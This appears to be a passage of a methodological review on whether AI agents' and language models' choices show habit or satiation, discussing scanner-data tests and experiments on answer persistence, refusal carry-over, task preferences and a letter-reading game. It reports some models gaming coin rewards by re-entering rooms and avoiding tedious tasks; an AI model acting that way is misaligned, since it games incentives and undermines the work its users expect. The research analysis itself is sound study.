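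The data came from shop scanners in two American towns in 2010 and 2011, covering 2,282 households and 801 cereals. Auer divided each household's purchases into periods, usually about three months long. In the main version of the test, habits could form for sugar and sodium. 54.7% of households passed when the test allowed for habits, compared with 52.4% when it didn't, a difference of 53 households.

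All 53 households passed only when Auer allowed for habits. Auer reports a highly significant difference between the results with and without habits, but no household could have passed only without them, because the habit model includes the model without habits as a special case. Habits could explain these 53 records, but a more flexible model would explain some extra records even if nobody had formed a habit.

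The pass rate was almost the same when habits could form only for sugar, only for sodium, or for all 23 characteristics. Auer concludes that the cereal purchases are not evidence of large sugar or sodium habits.

Most households that failed the test did so for a reason unrelated to their past choices. The test requires the price of each cereal a household buys to equal the total value of the cereal's characteristics, but shop prices also reflect promotions and profit margins. When Auer removed this requirement by treating every cereal as a separate good, 92.6% of households passed the version of the test without habits and 99.6% passed the version with them.

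The rest of the test was not very demanding. In half the periods, a household bought no more than two different cereals, and the scanner data contained no prices for the cereals it didn't buy. Auer's method lets these missing prices take any value, so a high enough price can explain why a household didn't buy a cereal. When Auer altered prices and quantities slightly at random, the altered records came about as close to consistent behaviour as the real ones.

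Scanner data record when people buy cereal, not when they eat it. A household that stocks up during a promotion and then buys nothing for a month could look as if it had tired of the product.

### What could replace prices in an AI agent's log

Logs of an AI agent's choices usually contain no prices or budgets. For example, a research agent might send sixty queries to database A and forty to database B when both are free and it could send any number to either. If the analyst can choose the missing prices freely, either a stationary or a history-dependent utility can explain any quantities.

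An experimenter can set both prices and budgets. Suppose an agent receives 12 credits in each of two sessions. In the first, a query costs 1 credit at A and 2 at B, and the agent sends 2 queries to A and 5 to B. In the second, the prices are swapped, and it sends 5 queries to A and 2 to B. It spends all 12 credits each time, even though the combination it chose in the other session would have cost only 9. No stationary utility function that always increases with more queries can explain both choices, but a utility function that also depends on the previous session's queries might.

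The charges have to vary as much as this, or the agent will have few chances to contradict itself, as in the Spanish survey. Credits also have to matter to the agent. If running out doesn't affect its work, it may ignore the charges, which would then reveal nothing about what it values. For Crawford's test, the agent would have to be able to save credits for later sessions, because the test compares spending across periods. The experimenter would also have to announce future charges, because the test assumes that the agent knows them when it plans.

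Shortages are easier to imitate than prices. Levine and Seiler's ideal experiment would randomly assign customers to switch brands, but shops are unlikely to allow this. With an AI agent, the experimenter can remove an option for one round, then restore it. In the example of the two towns, the chance of choosing A after such a forced choice was 50% without habits and 68% with them. Estimating that chance from a hundred separate runs would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, usually small enough to tell the two cases apart.

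Kong and colleagues could never observe what the same household would have bought after a different previous purchase, but an experimenter can make this comparison with an AI agent. The experimenter can restore the agent to the same saved state many times, make A its last choice in half the copies and B in the other half, and compare what the copies choose next. All the copies have the same lasting tastes, so a difference larger than chance must come from the forced choice. An experimenter could use the same method to tell whether a language model repeats an answer because it has already given it or because it would have given it anyway.

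## Language models that can see their own earlier answers

An experimenter can delete a language model's earlier answers from its context and see whether its next answer changes, but can't make a shopper forget last week's coffee. If the model's answer does change, the earlier answers may have altered its utilities. The model may instead have treated them as evidence about which answer is right, or used them to carry out an instruction.

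### Ten choices with and without a record

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six current language models choose between two letters, with nothing at stake. In a typical prompt, Foster told the model to choose J and the other letter with probability 1/2 each. Each model made ten choices in a row under the same instruction, either with or without a list of its previous choices in the prompt. Foster varied the letters and their order so that a preference for J or for the letter listed first would average out.

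The table shows how often each model chose the letter named in the prompt (J in the example) when the stated probability was one half.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |

With the record, every model except Nemotron came close to one half by alternating. These five models switched letters in 80–99% of consecutive choices, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. Nemotron switched in 41%.

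An analyst who fitted a logit model with a term for the last choice would wrongly find strong satiation. Switching 80% of the time implies that the letter just chosen is worth 1.4 less than the other, and switching 99% of the time implies 4.6 less. A stationary model fitted to the choices made without the record would wrongly give Luna a utility gap of 2.8 in favour of the named letter, although the prompt specified an even split. The estimated gap falls to 0.2 when Luna can see the record.

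### Why the alternation is probably not satiation

When the prompt stated unequal probabilities, the same models that had switched letters at almost every step repeated one letter up to ten times in a row. Haiku, Luna and Gemini chose the less likely letter in only 5, 25 and 17 of 960 decisions, where following the stated probabilities exactly would give about 166. If choosing a letter lowered the models' preference for it, they should have switched away from it whatever probabilities the prompt stated.

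Even if the instruction made the likelier letter more valuable, satiation would still not explain the answers. Stated odds of two to one correspond to a utility gap of only 0.69, and a penalty of 1.4 or more for repeating a letter would outweigh that.

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 behaved differently at unequal probabilities. They chose a given letter a nearly fixed number of times per sequence, and that number changed with the stated probability. At one half, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 46 of 48. At one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would produce each of these counts in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

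A model that followed the instruction correctly would ignore the list, because each choice is supposed to be a separate draw. These models seem to have treated the stated probability as a target for the whole list. That target can stay the same throughout the sequence while the letter that helps meet it changes. Adding the count of each letter to the state would make the utility stationary.

A model that alternates between J and F, choosing each half the time, could be filling a quota or satiating. An experimenter could tell these apart by writing the record of earlier answers. If the record shows J five times and then F four times, a model filling a quota of one half would choose F, to reach five of each. A model that satiates like the rebounding bandit, with half its satiation carrying over at each step, would choose J, because it has just had F four times and has almost recovered from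 J.

In separate choices, without a record of their earlier answers, Foster also offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. All six models used it in nearly every decision, and their average distance from the stated probabilities fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. The models roughly followed the prompt once they had a way to randomize, so they probably had no strong preference of their own for either letter.

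### When the record includes results

Records often also contain the results of past choices, which a model may use to predict what will happen next. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two older models choose between A and B a hundred times, and after each choice showed them what both options had paid. In each round of one task, there was an equal chance that A paid 6 and B paid nothing, or that A paid nothing and B paid 9.

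In an ordinary chat, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose B half the time. A stationary fit would imply that it was indifferent between the options, although B gave an average of 4.5 points per round and A gave 3. But in 100% of rounds, to the nearest percent, it chose whichever option had given more points last time. The simplest explanation is that the model acted as if the last result would recur, so its expectations about payoffs changed. Nothing suggests that it came to value points differently.

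The format of the record also affected choices. In another task, A always gave 0, while B usually lost 1 and occasionally gained 10. When GPT-4o mini saw its history as an ordinary chat, 92% of its choices matched the rule of keeping an option only if it had just produced a gain. When each new prompt also contained a summary of all past rounds, only 44% did. A history-dependent model fitted to one format may therefore fail in another, even though both contain the same past choices and results.

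### Holding to an answer

In Foster's experiment, the record made models switch. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the opposite when models answered factual questions. In their main experiment, they asked Gemma 3 12B for a city's latitude and gave it two possible answers. They then repeated the question in a second prompt, added some advice and asked for a final answer.

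The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was replaced by "xx". The other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. They tested 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations.

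Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When it received no advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones, purely because of randomness in its output and small differences between the prompts. With opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones.

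Other models showed the same tendency. GPT-4o, with no advice, changed 35.2% of its answers when it could not see them and 0.7% when it could. If all the questions were alike, the utility gap in favour of the first answer would have risen from 0.6 to 5.0 when that answer became visible. The questions differed, so these two numbers are rough. But lasting differences between questions cannot explain the result, because both conditions used the same questions and the hidden condition shows how often the model would have repeated its answer anyway.

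### Copying, evidence or consistency

One of several explanations Kumaran and colleagues tested was that the model copies a visible answer without considering the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the visible answer in 74.5% of cases when that answer was wrong and in 8.8% when it was the model's own. This rules out blind copying, but not a tendency to rely on a visible answer when the question is hard, because the wrong answers in this test were easy to spot.

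A second possibility was that the model relies more on text in its context than on knowledge stored in its weights. The researchers invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model needed no stored knowledge of them. It still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones.

In the most informative test, Gemma was told that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. It changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those hidden from it, a difference easily explained by chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own, which they attribute to a drive for self-consistency.

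This result calls for caution because the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning could have reduced the visible answer's influence regardless of who wrote it. A version that changed only the author would be more convincing.

The result is still odd if the model was using the visible answer as evidence. Another model's answer might contain information about the city that the model lacks, but its own earlier answer contains only what it could work out again. A careful reasoner would therefore give the other model's answer at least as much weight as its own, unless it had reason to think the other model was unreliable.

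Kumaran and colleagues also report that showing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated confidence from how strongly the model favoured one letter over the other as its next word, so a stronger tendency to repeat the letter would raise the measure even if the model's estimate of the latitude stayed the same. Asking for the latitude in degrees, or for a calculation that depends on it, would help to distinguish a change in belief from repetition.

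### Two errors that can cancel

The advice had a large effect of its own. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and hears opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Gemma overreacted to opposing advice when its first answer was hidden. Its confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have and ended 0.30 below the ideal level. When the answer was visible, its confidence ended 0.09 above that level.

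Seeing its own answer therefore brought Gemma closer to the right level of confidence overall, because its stubbornness offset its oversensitivity. An observer who sees only running sessions might conclude that Gemma weighs advice almost correctly and has no attachment to its earlier answers. The balance varies by model. GPT-4o ended 0.31 below the ideal with its answer hidden and still 0.25 below with it visible, so the same observer would call GPT-4o easily swayed and miss how firmly it holds to its answers when nobody contradicts them.

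### Refusals that run together

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for persistence over longer conversations. They asked three open-weight models sequences of questions and recorded whether each response showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing to answer. To test refusals, they used SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of questions that a model might decline.

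Their measure of persistence is the trace, the sum of two probabilities:

trace = P(refuse after refusing) + P(answer after answering)

If the previous response makes no difference, the trace is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of the time regardless of its previous response has a trace of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The average trace was 1.57 for SORRY-Bench and 1.59 for Do-Not-Answer. The models refused the next question about 90% of the time after a refusal and about 30% of the time after an answer.

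Simhi and colleagues describe this as a carry-over effect, but they had placed similar questions next to each other. They started with a random question, added the one most similar to it, and continued in the same way. Similar questions tend to receive similar responses even if the model cannot see its earlier answers.

Suppose a test contains two equally large blocks of questions. The model refuses 90% of the questions in one block and 10% in the other, whatever it did before. Ignoring the single step between the blocks,

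P(refuse after refusing) = (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

A refusal makes it likely that the conversation is in the first block, where the model will probably refuse the next question too. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.82 for answering after an answer, so the trace is 1.64 even though earlier answers have no effect on later ones. This is the heterogeneity Heckman described, but between questions instead of households.

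The blocks also reproduce a finding about longer histories. Simhi and colleagues measured how much a refusal raises the chance of a later refusal when every response in between was also a refusal. The increase was largest when the earlier refusal was one response back, and smaller but still positive when it was two or three back. In the example, the increases are 0.64, 0.39 and 0.08.

### What shuffling can and cannot show

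When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. If the model really is more likely to refuse a question about explosives just after refusing a similar one, an intervening question about tax could break the pattern.

But shuffling would also remove the pattern from the two-block example. In random order, a refusal doesn't help predict the next question, so the chance of another refusal is 0.5 and the trace is 1. A model could instead have no fixed tendency to refuse any of the questions, but repeat its last response 82% of the time when the topic stays the same. It would also have a trace of 1.64 in the ordered conversation and 1 in the shuffled one. Shuffling does suggest that any carry-over between unrelated questions is small.

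Asking every question alone in a fresh session would separate the two explanations. If the fresh refusal rates were 90% in one block and 10% in the other, the expected trace would be 1.64, and those rates alone would explain the observed trace. If every fresh rate were 50%, the expected trace would be 1, and the observed excess would have to come from the conversation.

Simhi and colleagues report no such baseline. Each of their refusal conversations begins with an example question that the assistant refuses to answer, so even the first real question comes after a refusal.

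They have a partial substitute in one test with Llama 3.1 8B, where they used a smaller pool of questions so that the same question appeared in several conversations. For questions the model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, they compared its responses after a refusal with those after an answer. The two probabilities for these questions add up to 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer. These sums cover one model and only borderline questions, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier traces, but most of the apparent persistence disappears when the question stays the same.

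The earlier conversation has some influence on whether a model refuses. The models always produced their most probable next word, so the same text should lead to the same response. Yet among questions that came up more than once in the ordered conversations, Llama sometimes refused and sometimes answered 9.7% in SORRY-Bench and 16.4% in Do-Not-Answer, so something earlier in the conversation must have made the difference. It either always refused or always answered each of the other repeated questions.

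Even asking the same question each time does not fully identify the cause, because a question that follows a refusal usually also follows a more dangerous request. That request, rather than the model's own refusal, may make the model more cautious. Replacing the refusal with an answer while keeping the user's request would separate the two influences.

### The evidence from hidden states

Simhi and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while processing a word. They took the hidden state at the first word of each response, averaged these separately for refusals and answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals, and between 6 and 14 degrees for factual errors, where the trace was only about 1.1. Across all models and data sets, larger angles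 went with larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

They call this a "geometric trap", meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to move between them. If so, the angle should matter whenever the model has to make that move. But after shuffling, the angles for refusals were still between 32 and 69 degrees, while the traces had fallen almost to 1. So the models could evidently move between widely separated states from one question to the next.

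The angle more plausibly measures how differently a model processes questions it refuses and questions it answers. A model that processes them very differently will also refuse some kinds of question much more often than others, so putting similar questions together will produce a high trace. The correlation would therefore appear even without carry-over.

A second measurement seems to show the effect of earlier responses more directly. When a model switched between refusing and answering in an ordered conversation, its hidden state turned by an average of only 74–94% of the full angle between its average refusing and answering states. In shuffled conversations, it turned by 97–101%. Simhi and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a remnant of the previous state. However, neighbouring questions in an ordered conversation are similar, so the switch will often occur at a borderline question.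 The model's hidden state for that question could lie between the two averages even in a fresh session. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish causation. To do that, they would have to change the hidden state left by an earlier response and see whether the next response changed.

### Essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of similar questions by assigning what GPT-4o wrote about first. They asked the model to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and answer four questions about Putin from its general knowledge.

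In the first study, which used 50 essays of each kind, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin were about one standard deviation higher than the control after it wrote a positive essay and about one lower after it wrote a negative one. Applying a method that assumes fixed preferences to a single session would lead to the conclusion that GPT-4o approves or disapproves of Putin, depending on which essay the researchers had requested.

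Lehr and colleagues borrowed the design from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People who write an essay against their own views often move towards the position they argued for, especially if they believe they chose to write it. A second study, of 900 conversations, therefore varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay, while others said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

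The average ratings, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 when the model was ordered to write one and 2.32, about a third larger, when it was nominally given a choice. Lehr and colleagues argue that positive text in the context would make later text more positive however the request was phrased, so the extra effect of choice must have another source. They suggest that this source is a functional analogue of a human self. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity, but these ratings did not explain the effect.

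Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that everything that influences a language model's answer within a conversation, including the words that offer a choice, works through the model's context. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. Cummins and colleagues also report that positive and negative essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data that they say invalidate this evidence, and stress that they claimed only that the model mimics dissonance.

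The essay result may be compatible with the finding from Kumaran and colleagues that attributing the answer to another model removed the effect, though the two seem to conflict. A single-letter answer contains no argument, so its influence depends largely on where it came from. An essay contains pages of reasons and loaded language, which could affect later ratings whoever wrote it.

The two requests differ in many words, any of which could explain the effect of choice. One check would be to swap the essays, placing those written under orders after the prompt that offered a choice, and vice versa. If the ratings depended on the prompt, the wording of the request would be responsible. If they depended on the essay, the cause would be some difference in the text that the quality ratings had missed.

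Even if the effect of choice were confirmed, it would not establish whether GPT-4o's preferences had changed, because the ratings are a few answers given immediately after the essay, in the same context. The essay would not affect ratings given in a fresh session.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

Another classic design for studying dissonance would be easy to run on language models, but its results can suggest a change in preference where there is none. Participants rank a set of objects, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank everything again. In many such experiments, the chosen object rose in the second ranking and the rejected one fell, which psychologists took as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

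Chen and Risen (2010) showed that the same result can occur when preferences stay fixed. Selinger and Tapp explain why in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2018). A ranking is a noisy measure of what someone likes, and the choice is a second measure, so it gives the analyst new information about preferences that already existed.

Suppose a language model rates many films out of ten, and an experimenter picks pairs with equal ratings. In every pair, the model has a lasting preference for one film, worth one point, which noise concealed in the first ratings. When it has to choose, it picks the film it likes better 80% of the time. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen film will now be ahead by

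0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points

The model's preferences never changed, but because the films were tied before the choice, it looks as if choosing one made the model like it more.

The size and even the direction of this artefact depend on which objects the experimenter offers. Selinger and Tapp simulated someone with a fixed ranking of twelve objects and random noise. They calculated the spread, which is the number of places the chosen object rises plus the number the rejected one falls. Its expected value was 0.70 when the choice was between the objects ranked sixth and seventh, but −1.03 when it was between the first and the last. The second value is negative because noise can only lower the object ranked first and raise the one ranked last.

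According to a theorem in Chen and Risen's paper, the average spread should be above zero whichever two ranks the experimenter offers, but they noted that the proof can fail for ranks that are far apart. Selinger and Tapp proved that the expected spreads for all pairs of ranks average zero. An experimenter who draws the ranks at random for each participant therefore avoids the artefact, but many of the resulting choices are too easy to produce dissonance.

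Another solution is to fix the two objects before anyone ranks them. If preferences don't change, the first and second rankings come from the same distribution, so swapping them cannot affect the expected spread. Swapping them also turns every rise into a fall, which reverses the sign of the spread. The expected spread therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

Chen and Risen used a control group that ranked the objects twice before choosing. The choice could not have affected either ranking, but it revealed information about lasting preferences. The ordinary group's spread was only slightly larger than the control group's, which is weak evidence that choosing changes preferences.

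People's second ranking may still differ from their first even if their preferences haven't changed. They remember what they chose and may adjust the second ranking to match. They may also think harder about the two objects during the choice and rank them more accurately afterwards.

With a language model, an experimenter can measure the artefact directly by collecting the first ratings, the choice and the second ratings in three fresh sessions. Nothing can pass from one session to the next, so any average shift towards the chosen film must come from noise and selection. The experimenter can then collect the second ratings again with the choice visible. If the chosen film gained 0.6 points in the fresh sessions and 0.9 with the choice visible, seeing the choice would account for 0.3 points.

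## Language models choosing among tasks and topics

An AI agent that chooses a task usually has to carry it out, whereas a model that rates a film doesn't have to act on its rating. Most researchers who study task choices start a new session for each one, so the model never sees what it chose before. A few continue the same session from one choice to the next.

### Twenty models choose their work

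In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models from ten providers choose between pairs of tasks. The model had to name its choice on the first line of its answer and then start on the task. None of the prompts mentioned an earlier choice. In one experiment the options were questions to answer, such as requests for troubleshooting or relationship advice. In another they were workplace tasks from GDPval, a collection covering 44 occupations.

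Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores with an extra term for the position of each option. Position strongly affected some models' choices. On the workplace tasks, being listed first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 257 for Llama 3.3 70B. After adjusting for position, the models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments, and technical work to real estate. The gap in utility between a model's favourite and least favourite kind of question was typically more than 3.5, enough for the model to choose the favourite 97% of the time.

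Nearly every model's favourite category was what Wang and colleagues call leisure. To create it, they asked models to write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt similar pieces. The models usually chose these questions over ones that people had posted on Quora. But the two sets differ in authorship as well as topic, since a language model wrote the leisure questions.

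A third experiment had models choose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items. Half the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For each model, Wang and colleagues averaged the chance of choosing the shorter version over a range of output lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model chose the shorter version for 80% of tedious tasks and 50% of creative ones, the difference would be 0.3.

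The gap was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. Among nine that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models also chose longer creative tasks more often, so a general reluctance to write cannot explain their results. Wang and colleagues find the aversion surprising because developers want models that will do tedious work.

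### Tiring of a task or disliking it from the start

A choice in a fresh session can still reveal satiation if the model anticipates it. But a model that picks five temperature conversions over ten may either expect to tire of them or dislike each one equally.

Suppose one agent satiates as in the rebounding bandit model, with a base value of 3, λ = 4 and half the stock carrying over. Successive conversions are worth 3, 1, 0 and −0.5 to it, and later ones approach −1. To another agent, every conversion is worth −1. The table shows the total value of each list.

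| Choice | Satiating agent | Agent with a fixed dislike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 conversions | 3 or 4 | −1 or −2 |
| 5 or 10 conversions | 2.75 or −2.01 | −5 or −10 |
| 10 or 20 conversions | −2.01 or −12.00 | −10 or −20 |

The smallest choice among the tedious tasks was between five items and ten, where both agents prefer the shorter list by nearly the same amount. A choice between one conversion and two would separate them, because only the satiating agent would take two. Another test would offer a choice between a single conversion and some other short task, first in a fresh session and then after forty conversions. The value of the single conversion would fall from 3 to −1 for the satiating agent and stay at −1 for the other.

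The model may keep the tedious list short to avoid mistakes rather than because it dislikes the work, since only the tedious tasks, and not the creative ones, have right answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for the probability that a patient is ill, ask separately for its decision, and use both to estimate how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. An experimenter could likewise ask a model to estimate how many mistakes it would make on each list, then check whether tedium still predicts its choice after accounting for those estimates.

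### What fresh sessions can and cannot show

A satiating agent's choices in fresh sessions reveal its rested values. The first bandit agent soon alternates between A and B, so utilities inferred from fresh sessions would correctly predict its first choice in a running session but get about half of the later ones wrong.

Wang and colleagues found cycles, in which a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Satiation could produce such cycles in a running session, but fresh sessions rule it out because the model has no record of its earlier choices. The cycles must have another source, such as randomness, position bias or the multiple rankings that Chawla and colleagues describe.

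Fixed utilities can predict choices accurately but fail to predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a utility to each outcome, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Three language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The text written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

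The judges could recognise better work. When the only difference was an instruction to try hard, the text written with it won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also had some effect, as texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. The utilities therefore described how the models chose between outcomes, but did not predict how well the models would work for those outcomes.

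The 94.4% figure shows that a single ranking fits new choices made under the same conditions as the old ones, but it is not evidence of stationarity. To test stationarity, Zhou and Ackerman would have had to fit utilities to choices made after one history and use them to predict choices made after another.

According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic also tests its own models' task preferences and reports the tests in the system cards (published documents about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. They list the dimensions tested as harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency, but do not list the model's own earlier choices.

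### Four rooms of letters

To see whether a preference lasts, a researcher has to let the model choose repeatedly. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did this with three Claude models. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity.

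The researchers then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing twenty letters. One room's letters were about the model's stated interests. The letters in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After touring the rooms and seeing a preview of every letter, the model could move between rooms, read a letter, or wait. It automatically replied to each letter it read.

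Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. The free condition had no coins. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins after its fourth letter and from then on had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for its interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, the model earned coins for entering a room: 2 for its interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 20 for criticism.

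The table shows the average number of letters read per session.

| Model | Condition | Interests | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4 | cost | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4 | reward | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | cost | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | reward | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
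| Sonnet 3.7 | free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | cost | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | reward | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

(These averages come from the figures for individual sessions. For Opus 4 in the cost condition, Tagliabue and Dung print averages of 3.5, 3.1 and 4.0 for the last three themes, which do not match their own session figures.)

When reading was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, and Sonnet 3.7 did not. A stationary logit model fit to the letters Sonnet 4 read would rate interests above coding by 1.15 in the free condition and by 0.24 in the cost condition.

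The models' behavior changed within sessions, which the totals don't show. Sonnet 4 typically read several letters in the first ten minutes of a twenty-minute session and then stopped. It described entering "a curious state of completion" and wrote one reflective diary entry after another. Opus 4 also spent much of its time waiting, and wrote that it needed to pause and integrate what it had read. Sonnet 3.7 stopped exploring after five to seven minutes in over 95% of test runs, so Tagliabue and Dung shortened its sessions to ten minutes. All this would look like satiation to an observer who saw only the models' letter reading.

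### Why the models stopped reading

A real shortage of letters explains almost none of it. The models read an average of 10 to 17 of the 80 letters, depending on the model and condition. A model emptied a room in only one of the 90 sessions, a free-condition session in which Sonnet 4 read all twenty letters about its interests.

A mistaken belief that no letters were left is a better explanation for why Sonnet 3.7 stopped reading than tiring of a theme. Its stated reason was that it had visited all the rooms and answered all the letters. When Tagliabue and Dung tried a prompt that counted the letters read "out of 20", the model finished every letter in a room before moving on. It may have taken the count as an instruction, but if it had stopped because it was tired of a theme, it would have had no reason to read on.

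Sonnet 3.7 also seems to have had a plan, since it read exactly two letters from each room in four of its ten free sessions. This resembles the quotas that some of Foster's models filled when choosing letters of the alphabet. Opus 4 also read exactly two letters from each room in one session, which the researchers ended early because the model wrote that it had finished exploring.

The program's limited memory could have contributed. It showed the model only its own last 100 actions and cut each of the model's replies to 80 characters. The number of letters in a room appeared only at the start, so eventually the model could no longer see it. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that this caused some of the loops in which Sonnet 4 misread its options and stalled.

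A short memory could also produce what looks like recovery from satiation. Once a letter drops out of the last 100 actions, the model no longer has a full record of having read it, and might return to the letter's theme for that reason. Waiting also counts as an action, so a model that has waited a hundred times sees mostly a record of its own waiting and may simply continue that pattern.

The diary entries are weak evidence of a change in preferences, because the program invited the model to write one every thirty seconds, or about twenty times in ten minutes without reading. The model came up with the content itself, but the repetition was partly due to this schedule.

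### Paying at the door

The coins affect the order of choices as well as the totals, because the model paid or earned them when it entered a room, not when it read a letter. With a fee, reading several letters per visit saves coins, which could look like habit formation. With a reward, the model earns the most coins by leaving and coming back as often as possible, which could look like satiation. Both patterns could occur even if the value of every letter stayed the same.

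The models did exploit the rewards. Sonnet 3.7 earned an average of 1,150 coins per session in the reward condition. Each entry paid at most 20 coins, so it must have entered rooms at least 57 times per session on average, but it read only about twelve letters. Sonnet 4 sometimes collected the reward by giving the command to move to the room it was already in. Measuring these models' preferences by room entries would therefore give very different results from measuring them by letters read.

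The fees are equally hard to interpret. Opus 4 read more letters about its interests when the room cost 20 coins than when it was free, although those letters fell from 42% to 36% of its reading. The coins had no use outside the game, and in the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 never finished with fewer than 128 of its 200 coins. Sonnet 4 did not understand that it could keep reading after paying once, and in some sessions it repeatedly paid to enter its favourite room without reading anything there.

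### Models that keep the same goal

In other ongoing sessions, models hardly ever switch goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, had five models play a fishing game forty times each. In every round, the model received offers of crab, octopus and fish and added one of them to its net. A full net scored a point, but switching to another animal emptied the net. The offers changed over the 300 rounds, so switching was often the better choice despite the lost catch.

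Claude Sonnet 4.5 left its first animal in only ten of the forty games, and only once in each. It switched too rarely for Molinaro and colleagues to estimate how good an alternative had to be for it to switch. GPT-5 also persisted more than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, switched too readily.

This persistence could be habit formation, but the rules penalise switching whenever there is something in the net. An agent that overestimated the penalty, or failed to see that switching could be worthwhile, would also persist. A cleaner measure would use only the first choice after each full net, when switching carries no penalty.

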